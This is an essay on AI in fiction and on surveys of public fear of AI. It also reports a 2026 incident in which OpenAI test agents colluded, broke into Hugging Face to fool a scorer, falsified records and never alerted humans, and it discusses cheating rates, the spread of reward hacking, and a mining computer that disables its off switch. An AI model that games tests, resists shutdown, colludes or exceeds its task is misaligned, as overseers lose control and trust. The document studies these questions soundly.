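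Dick later wrote, in a 1976 note reproduced by Philip K. Dick Fans, that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival" found in living things. His characters sometimes talk as if they did. Perine, for example, says the Kansas City factory is "afraid" of the flying bomb. The plot works just as well without any fear, because a network ordered to keep people supplied has to repair and replace its factories to do so. Dick's note also mentions the writer Tom Disch's view of the story as an early ecological warning, which fits O'Neill's main complaint.

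In *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, the roboticist Robin Murphy (2018) finds the factories implausible because they are too stupid to notice that they are overproducing but clever enough to withstand every attack. But the factories do measure need, by a standard that the war has made useless and that they have no authority to change. A machine can be resourceful in carrying out an instruction and still be unable to judge whether it makes sense.

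Murphy also describes a real factory that resembles Dick's, a heavily automated plant called Saginaw Vanguard that General Motors opened in 1982. It won awards and ran well, but General Motors was not selling enough cars to need its parts and closed it in 1992. Its owners could stop production, which Dick's survivors cannot do. In a 2017 television version of "Autofac", the survivors are androids that the factory built because it needed customers.

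### Automation without a machine mind

The machines in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) stay under human control. While most Americans were away fighting a world war, managers and engineers developed factories that needed only a few workers. Ten years after the war, the managers and engineers still run these factories, and almost everyone else in Ilium lives across the river in mass-produced houses and has little to do. Engineers recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, so that machines could repeat them without him, much as a player piano moves its own keys.

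Vonnegut based *Player Piano* on a computer-operated milling machine that he saw cutting turbine blades while he worked for General Electric in 1949. He said in 1973 that letting a little box make the decisions was not vicious, but was "too bad for the human beings who got their dignity from their jobs". The novel includes a giant planning computer, but it does not plot against anyone.

The machines follow their instruction to produce goods efficiently, and people could stop them at any time. Near the end, a crowd wrecks the automated factories and every other machine it can find, useful or not. The same people soon start repairing the machines, unprompted. A better off switch would not help Ilium, because the managers do not want to use it and many of the people the machines have displaced enjoy making them work.

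### Computers that run a ship or a mine

Films often put the machine in charge of a sealed workplace, where the people depend on it for their air. Drawing on their research into films about AI at work, Anandarajan and Simmers (2025) argue in *4 films that show how humans can fortify (or botch) their relationship with AI* that an AI that begins as a simple tool can become a challenger, companion or leader. In *2001*, *Alien*, *WALL-E* and *Moon*, however, someone has given the machine a secret instruction in advance, and the main change is in how much the people on board know about that instruction.

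In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL operates a ship taking five astronauts to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. HAL calls itself a conscious entity in a television interview. Dave Bowman, one of the two astronauts awake, says that HAL acts as if it has emotions, but that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real.

HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission, and moments later reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts retrieve the part and find nothing wrong with it. Mission control says HAL is mistaken, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off the sleeping astronauts' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters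 through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one, while HAL tells him it is afraid. A recorded briefing then plays, revealing that scientists had found evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth and that HAL alone had known this during the voyage.

The film never explains why HAL reported the fault. The report could have been a mistake, a lie or a test of the crew. The well-known explanation comes from the novel of the same name by Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick. In the novel, published a few months after the film's release, HAL could not reconcile its duty to be truthful with its orders to conceal the mission's purpose. The sequel film *2010* (1984) repeats this explanation, and HAL's designer blames the officials who made HAL lie.

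On this account, HAL is a victim of conflicting orders. Someone who has seen only the first film may remember a computer that makes an error, discovers that people plan to switch it off and kills them to stop them. HAL gives Bowman reasons that fit both readings. It says that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise and that it cannot allow him to disconnect it.

**Mother and Ash.** In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), the *Nostromo* is a commercial ship towing ore, and its seven crew members call its computer Mother. Mother wakes them early to investigate a signal, and under their contracts they lose their pay if they refuse. A creature attaches itself to one of them. Ripley, the officer in charge of the ship at the time, follows the quarantine rules and refuses to let him in, but the science officer, Ash, opens the door.

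Ripley later finds a secret company order in Mother's files to bring the creature back for analysis. All other considerations are secondary, and the crew is "expendable". Ash tries to kill her, and the others discover that he is an android when they knock his head off. Ash admires the creature, but he is acting on the company's order, not on a grievance. The crew has lost control of the ship to machines that are still obeying the company.

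Mother also follows an order of Ripley's too far. Ripley sets the ship to destroy itself, then changes her mind. She tries to reverse the procedure but finishes moments after the deadline for cancelling it, and the countdown continues. She escapes in a shuttle, and the explosion destroys Mother.

**AUTO.** In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), the company Buy n Large has sent people into space on cruise ships while robots clean up a polluted Earth. The clean-up fails, and the head of the company secretly orders the ships' autopilots to take control and never return. About seven hundred years later, a probe brings a living plant to one of the ships, the *Axiom*. The plant shows that people could go home, but AUTO, the ship's autopilot, tries to get rid of it. When the captain argues that the order is out of date, AUTO replies that this is irrelevant. AUTO wants nothing for itself and shows no sign of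 self-awareness. The captain struggles to his feet and turns it off with a manual switch.

The order may have been sensible when the company gave it, but the person who could have withdrawn it died centuries ago. WALL-E, the film's hero, has also been following an old instruction for centuries, crushing rubbish into cubes alone on Earth. He is harmless because he controls only himself and drops his work as soon as he meets someone he likes.

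In *Moon* (2009), Sam Bell is a cloned lunar miner whose employer lets him believe he is an ordinary man on a three-year contract. GERTY, the base's computer, looks after him, but it also keeps the company's secret, hides its conversations with managers on Earth and tries to keep him indoors. Its calm voice and single camera eye make it seem like another HAL.

But when Sam asks whether he is a clone, GERTY tells him the truth. It also enters a password so he can watch recordings of the clones before him, and later explains that helping him is what it does. Near the end, it suggests that he erase its memory so the company cannot use it to learn what has happened. GERTY has conflicting instructions, much like HAL in Clarke's novel, but it resolves the conflict in the worker's favour. The film does not establish whether GERTY cares about Sam or is giving priority to one of its duties.

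| Work | Instruction | Self-aware? | Why control fails | What stops the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reason" | Run the energy beam | Yes | Cutie does not believe that people made it | Nothing, but no harm follows |
| "Little Lost Robot" | "Go lose yourself" | Yes | The robot takes an insult as an order, under a weakened First Law | Gamma rays |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Run the economy without harming people | Unclear | The Machines put humanity before individuals | Nothing |
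| "With Folded Hands" | Serve, obey and guard people | No sign of it | Guarding overrides obeying | Nothing |
| "Autofac" | Supply people until others can | No | The network prevents others from producing | War between factories, but only for a time |
| *2001* | Complete the mission and keep its purpose secret | HAL says so | Unexplained in the film, conflicting orders in the novel | Bowman removes its memory |
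| *Alien* | Bring back the creature at any cost | Ash may be | The company's order sacrifices the crew | The crew disables Ash, and the ship explodes |
| *WALL-E* | Never return to Earth | No sign of it | The order outlives its purpose | A manual switch |
| *Moon* | Look after the miner and deceive him | Unclear | The company loses control when GERTY helps Sam | Sam restarts it, at its own suggestion |

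### Skynet

Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, is a defence system, not an industrial one, but it matters here because survey respondents name it more often than any other machine. Its story changes from film to film. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that the military connected a new defence computer to everything and trusted it to run it all. The computer became a new kind of intelligence, decided that all people were a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war. Reese does not mention anyone trying to switch it off.

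In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the military removes human decisions from strategic defence and puts the computer system Skynet in charge. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. It later builds machines to hunt the survivors and sends some back in time to kill the leader of the human resistance, first by targeting his mother before he is born.

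Like the machines that revolt, Skynet has a motive of its own, but much less of a grievance than most of them. Nobody has sold it or worked it to exhaustion, and the films mention no injury before the attempt to switch it off. Unlike Čapek's Robots, it doesn't have to seize weapons, because the military has already given it control of them.

The films also differ on whether anyone can stop Skynet. The heroes of *Terminator 2* destroy the research that would have led to it. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the war happens anyway, and the heroes discover that Skynet has spread through ordinary computers across the world, so there is no central machine to switch off. One of the heroes of the second film is an obedient machine, a Terminator that the human resistance has captured and reprogrammed to protect its future leader while he is still a boy. The Terminator stops killing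 people because the boy orders it to.

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet is self-aware and wants to survive, but an unconscious system could also have launched the missiles. If the military had ordered such a system to retaliate against anyone who tried to disable the country's defences, it might have treated its own operators as attackers when they tried to shut it down.

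## How typical these stories are and how well they match the dangers of real AI

Famous examples such as HAL, Skynet and Čapek's Robots may not be typical of AI in fiction. Researchers who have studied large collections of works disagree about how varied the fiction is, mostly because they chose the works differently and looked for different things in them.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, surveyed 300 works for a 2019 article, some of them fiction and some not. They identified four hopes that people attach to intelligent machines and paired each with a fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, later used the same pairs to question the British public, and defined them roughly like this:

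| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| **Immortality:** AI improves medicine so much that people live far longer, or forever | **Inhumanity:** people become more machine than human and lose their identity |
| **Ease:** machines do the work that nobody wants to do | **Obsolescence:** people lose their jobs to machines |
| **Gratification:** AI meets every desire, for instance as a perfect friend | **Alienation:** people come to prefer machines to one another |
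| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over others | **Uprising:** that power turns on its owners |

In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control of what they wanted.

Machines that spare people work can also make them obsolete, even when nothing malfunctions. In *R.U.R.*, Domin promises that the factory's robots will free everyone from work, while Alquist foresees that they will leave every worker unemployed. People gain if they choose to stop working and still have an income, but they may lose their income and standing if their employer makes that choice for them. *Player Piano* and "With Folded Hands" both show people becoming obsolete while the machines work exactly as their makers intended. A story about obsolescence doesn't need an intelligent machine, since the machine that gave Vonnegut the idea for *Player Piano* only cut turbine blades.

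Dominance and uprising are connected because a stronger weapon does more damage when it turns on its owner. Governments in *R.U.R.* buy Robots as soldiers, and the military in *Terminator 2* gives Skynet control of its missiles. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argues that the hope creates the danger. People imagine humanlike machines because only such machines could do what they want, but the same qualities would let the machines refuse. A robot soldier clever enough to work out what its commander meant could also find reasons to disobey.

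This explains Radius and Roy Batty well, but not the network in "Autofac", which never decides to disobey anyone. It also needs further argument before it applies to real systems, because a system can be highly capable without having the power to refuse, like a chess program that can beat any grandmaster but cannot decline a game.

The eight categories show which hopes and fears recur, but not how common each is. Because every category is a hope or a fear, they also leave out stories in which AI is only part of the setting.

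### Why other studies find more variety

In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with science fiction critics and writers to choose 115 fictional AIs. They looked for AIs that differed in their kind of intelligence, had a social side or extended human intelligence. They described each by a list of characteristics and used statistics to group similar ones into four types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The types differ mainly in how intelligent and how human the AIs are.

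Helpers and infrastructure include many machines with no face or ambitions, which people discussing killer robots tend to forget. But the team set out to collect different kinds of AI, so it was bound to find some variety. The team's two main dimensions also leave out danger, so a murderous ship's computer and a helpful one would be placed side by side if they were equally intelligent and equally human.

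The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* reports a similar result from films, animation, literature and games, where AI appears as a tool, supporter, companion and sometimes equal partner. However, hostile machines are easier to overlook in a study of relationships than in a study of fears.

Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, started from the gap between fiction's killer robots and the likely near-term effects of AI. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts and held a workshop to identify the themes that mattered for policy. They also led an analysis of almost 100 recent science fiction stories. The work was part of Finn's AI Policy Futures project. ASU News announced the project in *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch*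 (2018), with the complaint that "our fictional narratives aren't keeping up with the reality of AI" and keep recycling *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*.

That complaint is about the stories everyone knows. It would still be fair if new short fiction were full of credible near-future AI, because few people read new short fiction. Suppose that out of 100 works, 10 feature hostile machines and reach 50 million people each, while the other 90 feature harmless ones and reach 100,000 each. Hostile machines then appear in 10% of the works but about 98% of the viewings (500 million out of 509 million). A researcher who counted each work once would call this fiction varied, but it is narrow when measured by what audiences have seen, which is what cultivation theory is about.

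Jennifer Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars interested in the future of AI, who thought that the dominant stories present AI as either a threat or a technological cure and rarely cover its everyday uses. One interviewee described a "story crisis", in which people tell stories about AI to advance their own agendas. The interviewees were giving expert opinions about fiction and had not counted stories.

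Sci-fi Interfaces, a website about the design of fictional technology, compared the lessons of AI films and television shows with the demands in manifestos by AI experts. Its *Untold AI video* finds 29 demands that no story on its list conveys. Its *Untold AI* (2018) lists 12 lessons that appear only in fiction, two of which concern whether AIs are people and what status they should have. The site set these two questions aside because the experts' consensus was that general AI was still a long way off. That consensus has not lasted, so some of the "pure fiction" of 2018 now looks less remote. When stories and expert opinion differ, either may turn out to be wrong.

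### What an English-language sample leaves out

Cave and colleagues describe the four pairs as a pattern in "Anglophone Western" narratives. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI stories are "written for and by young, white men". A sample of such stories cannot show which stories people elsewhere grew up with. In Japan, for example, Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* began in 1952 and made a robot child a national hero.

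Frightening machines also appear in fiction written in languages other than English. *R.U.R.* is Czech. In Stanisław Lem's Polish book *The Cyberiad* (1965), an inventor builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter N. A rival tells it to do Nothing. The machine treats Nothing as something to make, rather than standing idle, and starts removing things from the universe one by one. By the time they persuade it to stop, much of the universe has gone for good. A sample limited to English would miss one of the best stories about literal obedience, as well as the friendly robots.

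### Whether the stories hide the people in charge

The political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction is drama and isn't meant to forecast technology. Drama needs characters and high stakes, so writers make their machines humanlike or all-powerful, regardless of what real machines can do. Hermann thinks such machines often work best as metaphors for social problems. People who take them literally get a distorted picture of AI and worry about vengeful, conscious robots instead of the organizations that buy AI systems. In Hermann's view, the real risks come from companies and governments that use AI to score, nudge, discriminate against, exploit and watch people.

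Part of this criticism is convincing. Software that wrongly rejects housing applications has no face or voice, and its victims may never learn that it exists. Cave and colleagues similarly worry that picturing AI as robots encourages people to think about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms.

Fiction can also mislead people by reassuring them. In the University of Cambridge article, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws, and calls this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device.

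The charge that fiction hides companies is weaker, at least for stories about machines at work. A company gives the murderous order in *Alien*, lies to its workers in *Moon* and limits its workers' lifespans in *Blade Runner*. In *R.U.R.*, the shareholders refuse to cut production after Robots have massacred civilians. Viewers may still forget the employer and remember only the monster, but only research on audiences could show whether they do.

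A metaphor can also be accurate about the machines. *R.U.R.*, for example, is right about how competition keeps a dangerous factory open. Some of what Hermann objects to as exaggeration is now closer to reality. In 1968, a computer that could discuss its work in ordinary English was a fantasy, but companies now sell access to such computers.

### Why danger does not require consciousness or malice

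Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI argue that a system could be dangerous simply because it is good at achieving a goal that leaves out something people care about. They do not expect it to become self-aware or to hate anyone.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, someone tells an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible and gives it nothing else to value. The machine would therefore turn whatever it could reach into paperclips, including things people need to stay alive. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then make no more paperclips.

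A machine does not need a will to live to resist being switched off. Imagine a mining computer that always picks the plan with the highest expected output of ore. It will produce 100 tonnes if it runs all week, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off on Monday morning, before it has produced anything. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 70 tonnes. If it first disables the switch, which reduces its output by 5 tonnes, its expected output is 95 tonnes. It disables the switch based only on expected output, without any fear of death or opinion of the operators.

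The operators could subtract 30 tonnes from the computer's score for touching the switch. Disabling the switch would then be worth 65 tonnes, and the computer would leave it alone. But the penalty prevents only the interference the operators thought of. If the computer could keep them out of the control room by giving up 5 tonnes, it would have the same reason to do so as it had to disable the switch, and the operators would have to think of that too.

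The argument shows only that such behaviour is possible. It assumes a machine that pursues one goal consistently, looks ahead and understands what the switch does. Developers do not build today's language models around a single quantity like tonnes of ore, so people have to watch the models to find out whether they act like the mining computer.

Critics sometimes attack a different argument from the one Bostrom makes. *Malevolent superintelligence*, an opinion piece in City AM, says he believes that intelligent machines will be "hostile to us". It dismisses the paperclip machine as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's poem of 1797, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know the words that will stop it, and floods the house. The comparison is a good one, but the broom isn't hostile, because it is doing what the apprentice told it to do. Norbert Wiener,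 the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the same poem in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to warn about automatic machines.

The piece makes a better objection, that AI has narrow talents. It compares AI to an eagle, whose superb eyesight does not make it a threat to humanity. If AI were that narrow, a badly chosen goal would do little damage. That objection has become harder to defend as AI agents have learned to plan and carry out long projects on computers.

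Stories about machines that follow orders too far describe this kind of danger well, and some were written long before computers could act on their own. Neither the network in "Autofac" nor AUTO in *WALL-E* needs consciousness or a grudge to be dangerous. Someone who had learned about AI from these two stories would have a better idea of what worries researchers than someone who had seen only the *Terminator* films.

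The machines in these stories still differ from real AI in how they get their goals. Fictional designers write an instruction in a sentence, and its wording causes the trouble. Developers shape a modern model largely by training it, often by rewarding results, and cannot be sure what it has learned to pursue, so it may understand an instruction perfectly and do something else.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

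In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research study what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

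OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to work out how to cheat on the test. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test.

**Pursuing a goal against instructions.** The agents were trying to get a passing score. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fiction's literal-minded machines, such as Lem's, which misunderstands "Nothing", are a poor guide to this behaviour because these agents understood the limits of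 their task and went past them.

Much of the agents' effort was also pointless. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. A Philip K. Dick story could easily include a huge organised effort to get past an obstacle that did not exist.

**Coordination.** One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. They developed ways to claim a job, put it on hold or veto a plan. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack took off quickly joined in. Čapek's Robots also organise in secret, but they want to rule, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test and help one another pass it.

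Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Before one such experiment, an agent wrote, "We should obey collective." HAL and Skynet kill people to avoid being switched off, whereas these agents sometimes accepted the end of their own run for the sake of a group that had existed for only a few days.

**Deception and restraint.** Agents falsified some records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer, mainly in small tests of whether it could be done. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A few showed scruples. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six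 agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

**Self-awareness.** The agents gave themselves names, weighed their own chances and wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered one another. A model trained on human text could produce such sentences whether or not it felt any excitement. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning but not consciousness, so it leaves open whether they had any sense of themselves as beings with interests, as Roy Batty does.

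The agents in the report thought they might find something useful on Hugging Face. The report describes no motive that resembles hatred or a grievance, and the agents did not complain about having an owner or plan revenge on anyone.

**Loss of control.** People lost control of the agents for several days, whereas in "With Folded Hands" they lose control permanently. In early July, after heavy activity by agents caused an outage, OpenAI paused some tests to fix a flaw that had given agents administrator access to an internal software repository. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and new agents had set up another message board by the evening of 8 July. Many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators could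 not determine. Hugging Face ended the attack the next day by shutting out the rest.

These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It could not question the main model involved, and it did not investigate whether the agents in the transcripts would have done something worse in other circumstances.

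### How common such behaviour is

Neither a dramatic incident nor a catalogue of failures can show how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the occasions when agents behaved well. By June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something.

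For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

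Differences this large suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, and that not every capable machine does it. This supports Hermann's view that people should pay attention to the companies. It also fits badly with stories in which any sufficiently clever machine turns on its makers. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a million similar runs would include about 8,000 with cheating.

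Testing agents one at a time may also miss how they behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

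The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem, with no record of teammates' submissions to copy from, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The faults that pass from robot to robot in *Westworld* (1973) are a fair picture of this result, although cheating spread among Vaid's agents by example and not through resentment.

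Some of the behaviour that Gray Swan counts as cheating is closer to that of the factory in "Autofac" than to a rebellion. In a case that Faisal describes, an agent was assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

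## What surveys show about science fiction viewers and fear of AI

Most people have seen a famous film about AI, but few mention one when a researcher asks them what AI is. Survey results conflict on whether people who watch a lot of science fiction fear AI more than others do. Some surveys found that these viewers are slightly more afraid, others that they are more supportive of AI, and others that they are much the same as everyone else. One group of researchers reported two of these results from a single set of interviews.

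### What people recall

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Most people had therefore seen at least one, and the minority who had seen none may be an unusual group.

Cave and colleagues included their four hopes and four fears in a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. Each was one sentence about what AI might do. Respondents said whether they had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, then rated from 1 to 10 how much it concerned or excited them and how likely it was to come true. The table counts people who chose one of the three most concerned or three most confident ratings.

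| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People mostly thought the better-known ideas were likely, but did not find them especially frightening. Only a fifth of respondents had heard the idea that people might come to prefer machines to one another, yet it worried as many people as losing their jobs did. Two of the supposed hopes, smarter weapons and a perfect artificial friend, caused more concern than excitement.

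Uprising is the idea closest to *The Terminator*, and 30% thought it likely. But the sentence they read was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention violence or rebellion. Someone could agree with it just because computers can beat people at chess. Some of the 44% who recognised the idea may also have heard it from a newspaper or a colleague rather than in fiction.

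Before showing participants these ideas, the researchers asked them how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Another 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", without saying where the feeling came from.

Americans mentioned fiction more often when the question was more open. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a national sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named science fiction. *Terminator* or Skynet was the most common fictional example, but it came up only 35 times, in fewer than 2% of responses. *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith came up 15 times, and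 HAL or *2001* ten times. Far more people, 554, mentioned robots.

Some of those 554 may have been picturing a Terminator, and since many people typed only a word or two, the counts probably understate how many had a film in mind. Even so, the people who named a film and the people who feared AI were mostly different people. About 13% of the sample described AI as a danger, including 56 people who said it would take over or end the world, but only about 1% mentioned both a danger and a fictional AI. After the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other differences, people who named science fiction were also about as supportive of AI as everyone else.

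Frequent viewers were more likely to name science fiction. The paper reports an odds ratio of 10.02 for this link, but its own regression coefficient of 0.28 implies only 1.32. Viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger.

People appear to pick killer robots from a list much more readily than they mention them unprompted. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 and asked them to choose from a list the images they associated with AI. Helpful robots were chosen by 647 people, killer robots by 527 and self-aware robots by 427. When the same people described AI in one word, only 11% named a future technology, often a fictional one such as HAL or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*.

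### Whether viewers are more afraid

The main survey evidence that science fiction viewers fear AI more comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee's *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017). According to Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of the research, in 2015 Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 US adults, randomly selected to represent the country, and asked how often they watched science fiction on television and at the cinema. About 26% reported moderate or high fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee adjusted for demographic differences.

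The link between watching science fiction and fearing AI was very weak. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that viewing could account for less than half of one per cent of the differences in fear. If the sample were split in half by viewing and again by fear, and answers followed the usual bell shape, about 52% of the heavier viewers would be in the more fearful half, compared with 48% of the lighter viewers.

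The correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.03), meaning chance alone would produce one this strong only about 3% of the time. A survey of about 1,500 people can detect differences too small to matter much.

Liang and Lee questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether the films came before the fear. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again six months later, in September and October 2020, so they could test whether the amount of science fiction people watched in March predicted how their support for AI had changed by the autumn. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

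The survey found no clear link between how often people watched science fiction and their support for AI. Viewing was measured on a four-level scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each level up went with a rise of 0.02 points in support, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.08. The difference between the least and most frequent viewers was probably between 0.1 points against AI and 0.2 points in favour. Following technology news had a clearer link to support, which differed by 0.3 points between people who followed it nearly every day and those who seldom did.

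Viewing was, however, linked to change in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the most frequent science fiction viewers had a predicted support of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for those who hardly watched any. The researchers had expected this, because news about AI was mostly favourable and might lead fans to dismiss the frightening films as exaggerations. Talking about technology was linked to lower support among frequent viewers, with a predicted 2.65 for those who hardly ever talked about it and 1.77 for those who did so nearly every day.

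The gap of almost a full point is between people at the extremes of two scales, all of whom are apparently assumed to follow almost no technology news. Few people who talk about technology every day are likely to follow so little news about it. In a more realistic comparison based on the printed coefficients, someone who watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology nearly every day has a predicted score only about 0.1 points higher than someone who rarely does any of these things, because the effects of the combinations almost cancel out.

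All the combinations together, including one between news and conversation, explained an extra 0.8% of the variation in support, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating their importance. They suggest that frightening films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones. This is plausible, but they did not record what anyone said.

### One survey, two headlines

In August 2020, before the second round of interviews, the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* gave a much more positive account of science fiction fans, reporting that 67% of frequent viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch science fiction. Brewer called fans "particularly favorable" towards developing AI.

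The news release and the later paper report the same survey, with the same interview dates in March 2020, national panel and funder. The release compares simple percentages, whereas the paper adjusts for how much people follow technology news, how much they rely on technology, their sex, education, income, politics and several other factors. After these adjustments, viewers' extra support in March shrank to 0.04 points per step on the viewing scale, which was not statistically significant. The paper also averages three questions about support, while the release's figures come from only one.

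Both descriptions can be accurate. A company could use the simple percentages to judge whether people at a science fiction convention would respond well to a demonstration of its new robot, but not to judge whether watching science fiction makes people friendlier to robots.

However, adjusting can also remove some of the influence that researchers want to measure. Suppose that *Star Trek* gets a teenager interested in technology, and the teenager starts reading technology news and ends up supporting AI research. An analysis that compares this person only with people who read as much technology news would leave out the influence *Star Trek* had through that reading. The adjusted figure excludes any influence that passes through news reading or the other habits in the model, so the full influence could be larger.

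Researchers have since cited the panel as evidence that watching science fiction is associated with support for AI. The simple percentages show this association, but the panel's reported finding applied only to viewers who also followed technology news.

Surveys more easily find support among viewers for technologies that do not yet exist. In an online survey of 1,015 US adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing ways to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable. People who followed science news were even more in favour. Fiction about uploaded minds is often grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about the dangers of technology, a man keeps uploaded minds as virtual servants, and in another, an uploaded mind is electrocuted repeatedly. Such stories may make the technology exciting despite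 the horror, or people who already like the idea may seek the stories out.

Studies of the robots people remember have found similar results. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who remembered more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. Participants also had more positive attitudes when the robots they remembered were humanlike or made them feel sympathy. *Optimus Primed* (Jaime Banks, 2020) found that the robots people remembered had little to do with their ideas about what real robots are, but sympathy for fictional robots seemed to go with kinder judgements of a real one. Neither study's results fit the idea that each additional film robot adds to the audience's fear, although people who are comfortable with robots may simply remember more of them.

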